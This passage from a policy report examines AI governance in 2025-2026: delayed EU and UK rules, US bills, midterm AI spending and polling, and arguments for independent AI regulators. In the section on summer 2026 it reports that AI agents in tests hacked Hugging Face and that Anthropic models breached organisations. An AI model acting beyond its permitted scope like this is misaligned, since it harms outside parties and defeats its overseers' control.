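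The EU's choice of which rules to keep was also the opposite of what short-termism would predict. It kept its duties on general-purpose models, which include those most likely to cause a catastrophe, and postponed protections against unfair treatment that people may suffer this year. Costs explain this better than the timing of the harms, because the postponed duties for high-risk systems fall on thousands of banks, hospitals and employers, whereas only a handful of developers make the largest models. The law that delayed those duties also banned AI tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent, from December 2026. Discrimination by a hiring system is hard for its victims to detect, but a woman who finds a fake naked picture of herself online knows what happened and can tell other voters.

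### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. It won a large majority that July. The government then repeated the commitment in vaguer terms in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament. More than two years later there was still no bill. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 did not list one, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law.

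Ministers have mostly said they want to consult first. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed the bill partly to stay close to the new Trump administration and partly because they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

If governments take unpopular decisions just after an election, Labour could have been expected to take one then. It had a majority of more than 150, up to five years before it had to face voters, and a written promise to cite. Competition with other countries, the United States as much as China, seems to have mattered more than electoral timing. Short-termism could still have played a part if ministers wanted the investment to produce jobs by 2029.

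### The hacks of summer 2026

Before July 2026, advanced AI acting on its own had caused hardly any visible harm. That month, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

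Legislators proposed many measures afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, links Congress's interest in cybersecurity to the breaches. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want victims to be able to sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack them. Another bill would have a federal agency write security standards for organisations that use agents. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new agency exists to protect the public.

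Some of this would have happened without the hacks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had released by 4 June, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. It would have overridden some state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced their FRONTIER Act on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The bill would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The hacks drew attention to the bill, but its sponsors had begun work when there was much less evidence of the risk.

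On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what he calls super intelligence, and he issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. The companies promised internal controls on what their models can do, staff to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the staff. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), a Czech news report on the follow-up, but no court can enforce it.

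The accord was signed at a public ceremony five weeks before the midterms, but the work was due after the election. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors and set up the internal teams by the end of 2026, and they want the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Of all the decisions since 2023, this one best fits the charge of electoral short-termism, because a government responded to visible harm with something that looked like protection but required nothing of anyone before polling day.

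The accord fits the other explanations almost as well. The companies got a promise instead of a law, as we would expect if lobbying explained the outcome. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) notes that Trump also opposed slowing AI down because he thought China would gain an advantage. The "Super Intelligence Force" he announced in October is meant to keep America ahead. But the accord does show that the White House felt some need to respond. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax, yet he still thought it worth being seen with a safety agreement in the month before an election.

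### What campaign money bought

The midterms of 3 November 2026 were the first American elections in which rival groups spent heavily to influence AI policy. Leading the Future wants light federal rules and no state rules, while Public First wants stricter rules. Scripps News reports that Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and that Public First had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Both groups therefore had donors with a commercial interest in the outcome.

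By NDTV Profit's count, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won, with two races still uncalled. The comparison makes Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI.

Neither group spent much on close races. HR NEWS (2026) reports *The Intercept*'s analysis of official filings, which found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The November results are therefore a poor measure of the power of AI money.

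The best test was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's first target. The group spent about $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost by about four percentage points. HR NEWS reports that a group backed by Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million on the winner, Micah Lasher, who also had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman. With that included, Bores's side was outspent by roughly $18 million to $15 million. Nobody can say whether Bores would have won without this spending.

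His defeat was meant to frighten other legislators, but it may have had the opposite effect. After OpenAI's employees protested, Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million. Two other legislators who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, won seats in the House with help from Public First. Rutinel's win is more impressive because he unseated a Republican, although 2026 was a very good year for Democrats everywhere.

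Candidates backed by the AI industry did not always adopt its views or win. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Its network spent at least $4 million supporting Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline" according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), defeated her.

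Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were "AI boosters" on its scorecard of votes and statements. That proportion means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too. CBS News (2026) explains the whole result more simply, saying that voters were angry about the economy and wanted to punish Trump.

Political spending is probably more effective at stopping laws than at choosing legislators. A federal AI law must pass both chambers and needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so a company trying to block one needs only a minority of senators. Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point after the election to argue that reformers should seek a broad coalition. If so, the industry can keep Congress from passing AI laws even if it loses most of the public arguments about AI.

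### What worried the voters

Polls disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Other polls suggest that AI hardly mattered. The figures below come from *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin), Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* and an analysis by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

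| Poll | What it asked about AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Whether AI and data centres were a factor in the vote | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| Pew | How important AI is to the vote | 44% very important, 11th of 16 issues |
| AP-NORC | Whether new AI laws should be a high priority for Congress | About 40%, against 80% for living costs |
| Gallup | How important AI and data centres are to the vote | 10th of 11 issues |
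| New York Times/Siena | The single most important issue | AI and data centres below 1% |

These results are consistent. A voter who cares most about prices, then healthcare, then AI will call AI a major factor when NBC asks but won't name it when the *Times* asks for one issue. Politicians want to know how many people would switch their vote over AI, which none of the questions measures directly. That share is presumably well below 56 per cent but could still be enough to decide a close race.

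NBC's question also covered data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, and people who oppose those may be thinking about their electricity bills. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) attributes the opposition to electricity rates, water use and doubts about how many jobs the centres create. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports on an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their view of data centres in their own words. Of these, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of power and water. Another 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI and its makers, including one who wanted AI "proven safe" before anyone used it on a large scale.

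Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres and similar projects, 21 of them in Ohio. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, announced during the campaign that the state would stop issuing permits for data centres. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who said his pause existed in name only. His reversal shows how quickly an elected politician can move when voters see a harm that they blame on AI. It also suggests that politicians act for the reasons short-termism predicts, since people notice noisy buildings and higher bills before the next election.

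Restricting data centers may do little to change how AI systems behave. A moratorium in one county can slow a company down and might give regulators some time, but it sets no tests or thresholds for those systems. The Cato Institute points to Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia as a sign that the work will move elsewhere.

Some voters do worry about catastrophe. In an October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, 65 per cent a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, and a third a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only 38 per cent were "very" concerned.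 So about a third of Americans appear to take the risk of extinction seriously, and about twice as many worry about hacking and job losses.

Younger people were more pessimistic. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those over 40. This gap fits Thompson's account of presentism, because the young will live with the consequences for longer. They may also be more worried about finding a first job. Most people over 40 agreed that AI was bad for society, so the old were not outvoting the young on this question.

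The polls complicate the claim that elections lead governments to neglect AI risk, because voters say they want more regulation. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of Americans would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and the ABC poll found that two-thirds, including 54 per cent of Republicans, thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. A politician who cared only about votes should have been happy to pass such rules, particularly since the companies that would pay for them are so unpopular.

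Most people want AI rules, but few will desert a party that fails to provide them, probably because they give the issue low priority. In spring 2026 only 6 per cent of senior congressional staff put AI or data centres among voters' top three concerns, while 93 per cent named inflation and the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). The October polls suggest that the staff were roughly right about the ranking, though they may have underestimated how much anger about data centres would raise the issue's priority.

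Voters also seem less attached to the race with China than their leaders are, although they haven't rejected it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that most Americans wanted to slow AI down but also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The United States can do both only if China slows down too. After the election, a Republican lobbyist said in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) that the message about beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to".

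### Congress and the states since the vote

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will control both from January 2027. Six days after the election, the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on building permits that would also protect households from the energy costs of data centres. The bill still needs a final vote, according to Crowell & Moring. Senators had introduced it in September, so the election did not create it, but household electricity costs were still the first AI problem on which the Senate moved.

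Work on frontier safety has continued more slowly. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a stricter FRONTIER Act. The original would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The new version would preserve state laws that protect people better. Lau and colleagues report that it would also require audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Representatives from both parties have also started an AI safety caucus to help Congress respond when systems malfunction.

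Trahan's rewrite is good evidence that an election can change AI policy. In June her bill gave the industry much of what it wanted on state laws. By late November, with a Democratic majority incoming, she no longer needed to make that concession. Lobbying shaped the earlier version more than the later one, though the companies will have other chances to influence the bill before any vote.

Both parties want tighter rules on trade with China. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House each supported adding limits on chip exports to the yearly defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world, had lobbied for months to sell chips there, so lobbying alone cannot explain the support for limits. Rivalry with China can, because it makes legislators oppose rules that slow American companies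 and favour rules that slow Chinese ones.

Trump has not changed course. Lidovky.cz's *Budu spolupracovat se státy, které chtějí zbohatnout díky AI, napsal Trump* reports that three days after the election he wrote that he stood "one hundred per cent" behind super intelligence and would work with states that wanted to get rich from it. Even if every Democrat in the Senate supported a safety bill, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster and eleven to override a veto. They would need those votes however patient voters were, so divided government can lead to inaction even if nobody is short-sighted.

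States may act sooner than Congress. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and Hinojosa has promised Texans laws to protect them from the effects of data centres. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety plans and report incidents. He argues that states have stepped in because Congress has not, and he opposes even a three-year federal override of state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

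Like Anthropic's draft bill, several federal proposals would not cover a danger that built up slowly. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power applies only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. These conditions are reasonable for such drastic powers, and they would allow a response to another attack like the one on Hugging Face if it did enough damage.

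## Independent agencies as a remedy

The European Union and Colorado both imposed duties on AI companies and then postponed or replaced them shortly before anyone had to comply. If elected governments tend to do this, it might help to give some decisions to people who don't stand for election. Most democracies already do so with interest rates. A finance minister would often like cheaper loans in the year before an election, so the law leaves the decision to a central bank whose governor the minister cannot easily dismiss.

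Independent agencies could help govern AI in two ways. An official with a ten-year term has less reason than a minister to ignore harm that will arrive after the next election. She may also keep a promise that a minister would break. Economists have mostly studied the second problem, and they find that even a government that cares as much about 2060 as about next week can have trouble keeping its promises.

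### Promises that are hard to keep

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate time inconsistency with houses on a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built there, so the government announces that it will never pay for levees. But once the houses are standing, protecting them is worth the money. Builders know this, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. The government makes a sensible choice at every step, yet the outcome is worse than if nobody had built there. Kydland and Prescott stress that the fault is "not due to myopia".

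Their main example is inflation. If prices rise faster than people expected when they agreed wages, firms hire more workers and output rises for a while. In a common version of the model, the government chooses inflation $\pi$ to minimise

$$L = \pi^2 + \lambda(\pi - \pi^e - k)^2$$

where $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expect, $k$ is the extra output the government wants, and $\lambda$ is how much it cares about output compared with inflation. People form their expectations first. Taking those as given, the government does best by choosing

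$$\pi = \frac{\lambda(\pi^e + k)}{1+\lambda}$$

Let $\lambda$ be 1 and $k$ be 3. If people expect no inflation, the government's best choice is 1.5 per cent. But people can work that out, so they expect 1.5 per cent, which makes 2.25 per cent the best choice, and so on. The process stops only when people expect what the government will choose. Putting $\pi^e = \pi$ into the formula gives $\pi = \lambda k$, or 3 per cent. Because nobody is surprised, the country has 3 per cent inflation and no rise in output.

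In this example the government's loss is 18. If it could bind itself to zero inflation, its loss would be 9. A promise wouldn't be enough, because if people believed it, the government could break it and reduce the loss to 4.5.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, ask whether fear of losing the public's trust could keep a government to its promises as a law would. In their model, a government that breaks its promise loses that trust for one period. With the numbers above, it gains 4.5 now by cheating and loses 9 in the next period, so it keeps its word if it cares about the next period at least half as much as about this one. A government that expects to lose the election may not care that much, so short-sightedness can remove this informal remedy for time inconsistency, even though it doesn't cause the problem.

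Barro and Gordon's own version is more pessimistic. They value surprise inflation slightly differently, which makes the gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation as large as the later penalty. A government that discounts the future at all therefore cannot keep that promise. It can keep only a more modest one, and the more impatient it is, the closer inflation comes to the level people would expect if it had promised nothing.

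### Central bankers who dislike inflation more than voters do

Rogoff proposed in 1985 that the government should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and then not interfere with her decisions. If her $\lambda$ is 0.2 instead of 1, inflation settles at 0.6 per cent instead of 3. Judged by the public's priorities, the loss falls from 18 to 9.36, which is almost as good as a binding rule. The drawback is that when an oil shock puts people out of work, she will do less about it than the public would like. Rogoff therefore advised against appointing someone who cares only about inflation. The central banker also needs protection from dismissal, or the minister will replace her the first time she refuses to cut rates.

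The best-known evidence comes from Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, who in 1993 compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and more than 7 per cent in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Countries with independent central banks did not have noticeably slower growth or higher unemployment. This is what the model predicts, since people expect the extra inflation and it therefore does not raise growth or employment.

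Later economists doubted that independence was the cause of low inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have insisted on stable prices even if their central bank had not been independent. Adam Posen argued that financial firms, which dislike inflation, lobby for both low inflation and an independent central bank to deliver it. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that legal independence explained little about inflation once they accounted for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade and political stability.

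Sudden changes within one country are more persuasive. In May 1997 Britain's new Labour government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates, and investors lowered their expectations of long-run inflation. By contrast, President Erdoğan dismissed three governors of Turkey's central bank between 2019 and 2021 while demanding low interest rates, although Turkish law described the bank as independent throughout. Turkish inflation passed 80 per cent in 2022. The war in Ukraine raised prices everywhere that year, but by far less in most countries.

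Central bank independence probably lowers inflation, but by less than the early comparisons suggested, and only where politicians respect it. According to *"Rules Rather Than Discretion" After Twenty Five Years*, economists have explained very little about how central bankers gain credibility. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the arrangement for AI, since a new agency would start with no reputation.

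### An AI threshold that nobody believes in

A government could easily get into the same difficulty with AI. Suppose it announces that it will halt any model that can give expert help with a biological weapon. Developers can stay below this threshold by spending $2 billion on safeguards. If a model crosses it, halting the model would cost the country $10 billion in lost business, while leaving it in use would do $6 billion of damage on average. (All the figures are invented.)

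If developers believe the government's threat to halt their models, they pay for the safeguards and the government never has to act on it. But once a model has crossed the threshold, halting it costs more than the damage it would do. Thousands of firms may already rely on it, and the developer can warn that Chinese competitors will take its customers. A sensible government gives in. Developers foresee this and skip the safeguards, so the country suffers $6 billion of damage that it could have avoided for $2 billion.

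An agency with the same priorities as the government would give in too, however secure its director's job. To hold firm, it would need a law that left it no choice, or a director who feared catastrophe more than the public did. A director who counted every dollar of damage as two would halt the model, and developers would know it. She would also halt a model that had crossed the threshold despite its developer's best efforts, and halting it would cost the country $4 billion more than leaving it in use.

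Electoral short-termism is a different problem. Suppose an AI model already in use is expected to cause $30 billion in damage, only $5 billion of it before the next election. A minister who thinks only about the election leaves the model in use, because halting it costs $10 billion immediately. An official with a ten-year term and ordinary priorities halts it. Job security is enough to solve this problem, but it doesn't solve time inconsistency, so people who recommend an independent AI agency need to say which problem they mean.

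Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* applies Kydland and Prescott's idea to prudential regulation, the rules meant to stop banks from failing. Banks are probably a closer parallel to AI than inflation is. Governments want bankers to believe that they will let a reckless bank fail, but when a large one is about to collapse, a rescue looks less harmful than letting it fail. A developer whose models ran payment systems and hospital records could also become too important for a government to stop.

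An independent body might also win over voters who doubt that AI rules will last, since experiments by Jacobs and Matthews suggest that people care who is in charge of a public investment. The experiments did not cover AI, where voters may be more suspicious of experts who used to work for AI companies.

### Where central banking is a poor guide

Anyone can judge a central bank's performance by the monthly inflation rate, but nobody can count the catastrophes that an AI agency prevented. If the agency halted ten models and no disaster followed, it might have saved millions of lives or wasted billions of dollars, and its critics and defenders could argue indefinitely about which. An agency that halted nothing would look equally successful until a disaster occurred.

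The monetary model also understates the sacrifice that commitment would require for AI. A credible promise of low inflation sacrifices nothing in the long run, because the gain that the government gives up was never really available. Halting an AI model sacrifices real benefits even when everyone expected the halt. If the model would have helped to find a new antibiotic, patients wait longer for the drug. Economics offers no neutral way to decide how many such losses are worth accepting to reduce a danger of uncertain size, so somebody has to make that judgment.

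Central banks mainly use one instrument, the interest rate, although many have also bought large quantities of bonds since 2008. An AI agency would have to choose among tests, audits, security requirements, limits on computing power and outright bans, each of which hurts different groups. A requirement for expensive tests favours large developers over small ones, and a ban on publishing a model's parameters hurts universities and firms that want to adapt it. Interest rates also favour some people over others, but a central bank can raise them one year and lower them the next. A company that loses its market during an eighteen-month halt may never recover it.

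An AI agency would also find it harder to learn from its mistakes. A central banker who misjudges the economy usually finds out within two or three years and can correct the mistake. Barro and Gordon's model also depends on a next period in which the public can punish a broken promise. There may be no such period after an engineered pandemic that kills half the population, or under a regime that no later government can remove.

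### Tucker's tests

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, deputy governor of the Bank of England until 2013, asks when a democracy may properly give power to people whom nobody elected. He argues that legislators should delegate only if they can state a goal clearly enough to monitor it, the public's preferences about it are fairly settled, and the government has trouble committing itself. They should also have good reason to think that the agency's tools work. The agency must not make big choices about who gains and who loses, or about a society's values. The legislature must be able to oversee the agency, and the agency's leaders should be able to earn enough public esteem from the job to care about doing it well.

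A general mandate to make AI safe would fail several of these tests. "Safe" could cover biased hiring software, lost jobs, children's attachment to chatbots and human extinction. An agency that had to rank these would be making the kind of choice that Tucker reserves for elected politicians. Public preferences are not settled either, since most Americans want to slow AI down but also want to stay ahead of China.

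A narrow mandate works better. Hardly anybody wants AI to help terrorists make a pathogen, so the legislature could set a legal limit on how much help a model may give, and leave the agency to decide whether a particular model exceeds it. Britain divides monetary policy similarly. The Treasury sets the inflation target, currently 2 per cent, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet that target. Elected politicians would still decide how much danger to accept, and would have to defend that decision in public before they knew which company it would affect.

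Even the narrow mandate has a weakness, because testers can show that a model is able to do something dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is not. A model that refuses a tester's request may comply when somebody else phrases it more cleverly. Until tests improve, the agency would often be making a judgement while appearing to report a measurement, which is a poor reason to take a decision away from politicians.

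Ministers can keep a limited power to overrule an independent agency, which helps answer the fair objection that it would be unaccountable. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury can take control of interest rates in extreme economic circumstances if it thinks the public interest requires this. It must put its order before Parliament, and the order lapses unless both Houses approve it within 28 days. An AI law could similarly let ministers overrule a halt only if they did so openly and won a vote, which would stop them from yielding to a company quietly.

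Preventing lock-in is much less suitable for delegation. An agency with that task would have to judge which uses of AI by the police, the army or the governing party gave somebody too much power, and it would be judging the politicians who created it. It would also have to decide which values later generations should be free to change. A legislature could at least give it a more concrete task, such as checking that a new government can alter or switch off every AI system it inherits.

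### The institutes and the office

The public bodies that currently examine frontier models are not independent in Tucker's sense. British ministers set up the AI Safety Institute within the government's science department in November 2023. That month, the Biden administration announced an American institute of the same name within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce. The European Commission established its AI Office in early 2024, and the AI Act then gave the Commission powers that the office exercises on its behalf.

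| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministerial decision, with no statute of its own | Executive decision, with no statute of its own | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act |
| Funding | The science department's budget | The Department of Commerce's budget, which Congress votes each year | The Commission's budget |
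| Who can replace its head | The department | The commerce secretary | The Commission |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model and fine its developer |

Politicians have already redirected the British and American bodies without needing a vote. In February 2025 the British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also gave it the job of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. Each elected government was arguably entitled to set new priorities, and an independent agency would take away that freedom.

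Stix (2021) warned in *Foundations for the Future* that early decisions about AI institutions could have lasting effects because institutions are difficult to change once they exist. The two renamed institutes suggest that this difficulty depends on an institution's legal form. Ministers can redirect a body they created by announcement simply by making another, whereas amending a statute usually takes months and gives opponents a chance to object.

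The European Union has the strongest powers but has not separated them from politics. Stix notes that the European Parliament called for a European AI agency in 2017 and again in 2019. The AI Act instead left the Commission to enforce the rules for the largest models, with power to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Commissioners have considerable protection from any one country's elections, because they may not take instructions from national governments and the Parliament can remove them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. But the Commission also wants to attract AI investment and negotiates trade with Washington, so it may have reasons of its own not to recall an American model.

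Capture by industry is a more immediate risk for the British and American bodies than for the AI Office. They test models before release because developers let them, and a company that dislikes a report could give them less access to its next model. The two bodies also need staff who understand frontier systems, many of whom have worked for the developers or could earn far more by joining them. A legal right of access, such as the Commission has, removes the dependence on developers' consent but does not solve the staffing problem.

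Independence from ministers could make capture worse. Few outsiders can judge whether a technical agency has been too lenient with a developer, and voters would have no minister to blame. A levy on developers, like the one British financial firms pay to fund their regulator, would protect the agency's budget from the Treasury but give the companies a reason to oppose new hiring. But lobbying can sway elected politicians too, as the veto of California's first safety bill suggests. Publishing test results and making officials wait before they take jobs with companies they have tested would help whether or not the agency is independent.

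### The Climate Change Committee

Britain's Climate Change Committee is the nearest precedent for an expert body that deals with dangers decades away. Parliament created it in the Climate Change Act 2008, which passed with only a handful of votes against. The committee recommends a limit on the country's greenhouse gas emissions for each five-year period. The government sets each limit about twelve years in advance, with Parliament's approval, and must publish its reasons if it departs from the advice. The committee also reports every year on whether the country is on course, and ministers must reply.

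The committee, like a commissioner for future generations, cannot give orders, but it has had influence. Parliament set each of the first six limits at the level the committee recommended. In May 2019 the committee advised the government to aim for net zero emissions by 2050, and the target was law by the end of June. Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan studied references to the committee in parliamentary debates and found that politicians from different parties treated it as a trusted source and often used its work to argue for stronger policy. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues have since examined independent advisory and oversight bodies as one of several ways to counter short-term bias in politics.

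The committee's effect on emissions is harder to judge. Emissions have fallen to about half their 1990 level, but they were already falling before 2008, and much of the later decline came from replacing coal power with gas and wind. Ministers have also accepted distant limits more readily than the policies needed to meet them. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government put back the end of sales of new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035, and the committee could only criticise. Campaigners, however, used the Act to challenge the government in court, and in 2022 and 2024 judges ruled that its plans for meeting the limits were unlawful.

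Ministers can weaken such a body without changing its statute. After the committee's chairman, Lord Deben, left in 2023, it had only an interim chairman for about two years. Almost every member of Parliament once supported the statute itself, the Climate Change Act, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won the next election. The former prime minister Theresa May, whose government had legislated for net zero, condemned the plan.

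Australia's experience shows that a statute is still worth having. In September 2013, within days of taking office, Tony Abbott's government abolished the Climate Commission, which informed the public about climate science and had no basis in statute. It also tried to abolish the Climate Change Authority, which advised on emissions targets, but Parliament had created that body by law and the Senate refused to repeal it. The authority survived with far fewer staff. Like the commission, the British and American AI institutes have no statute to protect them.

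An AI committee modelled on Britain's climate committee could recommend danger thresholds, report each year on whether the government's testers were competent to apply them, and require ministers to explain any disagreement. Parliament would still make the decisions, so most of Tucker's worries about legitimacy would not arise. The committee would also supply the credible monitor that Rogoff's model of elections lacks. But the climate committee can compare tonnes of emissions with a legal limit, and an AI committee would have no such number. It also could not set thresholds twelve years ahead, because nobody knows what models will be able to do even two years from now.

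### What an American president can dismiss

A British government needs an act of Parliament to abolish a statutory agency, but a US president who dislikes an agency's decisions can now, in most cases, dismiss the people who made them. In March 2025 Donald Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump told them instead that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

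On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the statute was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, he must be able to remove anyone who uses that power for him. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court had protected the same commission on the theory that its work was partly legislative and partly judicial. The majority overruled what was left of that precedent and held that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a legal mandate against private parties.

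An AI commission that could forbid a company to release a model would meet that description. Its members could lose their jobs the day after refusing to approve a model. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) lists agencies whose protection the dissenting justices now consider doubtful. Among them is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and would be an obvious template for a body that licensed AI. The article also predicts that agencies will change more with each election, which independent agencies are meant to prevent.

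The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to uphold the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), this is so far the only exception to the rule in *Slaughter*. The majority relied on history, treating the Federal Reserve as a descendant of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation had kept free of political control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions. If later courts also look for founding-era precedents, an AI regulator will have trouble finding one, however good the economic argument for its independence.

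The Court based its defence of the ruling on accountability. When officials use power badly, the majority wrote, the people should know whom to blame "and whom to fire". This works better for visible failures than for prevention, where voters may never learn that an official deserved to be fired. The majority had a better reply to people who hope that experts will rise above politics, arguing that agencies free of the president often become more subservient to Congress. All members of the House of Representatives face an election every two years, so an AI commission that depended on them for its budget might be tied to a shorter electoral cycle than the president's.

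After *Slaughter*, Congress may still create independent bodies to assist it with its own work, and the Court distinguished gathering information for legislators from enforcing the law. The members of a body that tested models and reported to Congress might therefore keep their protection from removal, although a power to force companies to hand over their models could bring the body closer to enforcing the law. Such a body could warn the public about a dangerous model but would have no power to block it.

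Congress could also change what happens when officials do nothing. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and the agency has this power even though the president can dismiss its commissioner at any time. If the law treated the most capable AI models the same way, a government could still give in to a developer, but only by approving the model on the record, against the evidence of its own tests. But a slow or timid agency would also hold back harmless models, because officials get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for a benefit they delayed.

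Judges are another possibility, since a president cannot dismiss them. Anthropic's draft bill relies on a judge, but only the Department of Commerce could bring the case. The Supreme Court treats the decision whether to sue as executive power, so a president could protect a favoured company by telling the department not to sue. Congress could avoid this by letting states or injured people sue as well. States could also set up their own agencies, because *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers, not governors'. However, a federal law overriding state AI rules could leave those agencies with little to enforce.

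The ruling matters most for lock-in. A president who wanted to use AI to keep his party in power would have every reason to dismiss a commissioner who objected to how the police or the army used it. A regulator inside the executive branch is therefore weak protection against that danger, even if its leaders are brave and competent. The president would find it harder to remove courts, states and a Congress willing to withhold money.

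## Commissioners and parliamentary bodies for future generations

A future-generations commissioner speaks up for the people who will live with a decision later, but usually leaves the decision to politicians who face elections, whereas an independent agency takes it away from them. Supporters of such commissioners see presentism as the main problem and think it would persist even if every voter were patient and every government kept its promises.

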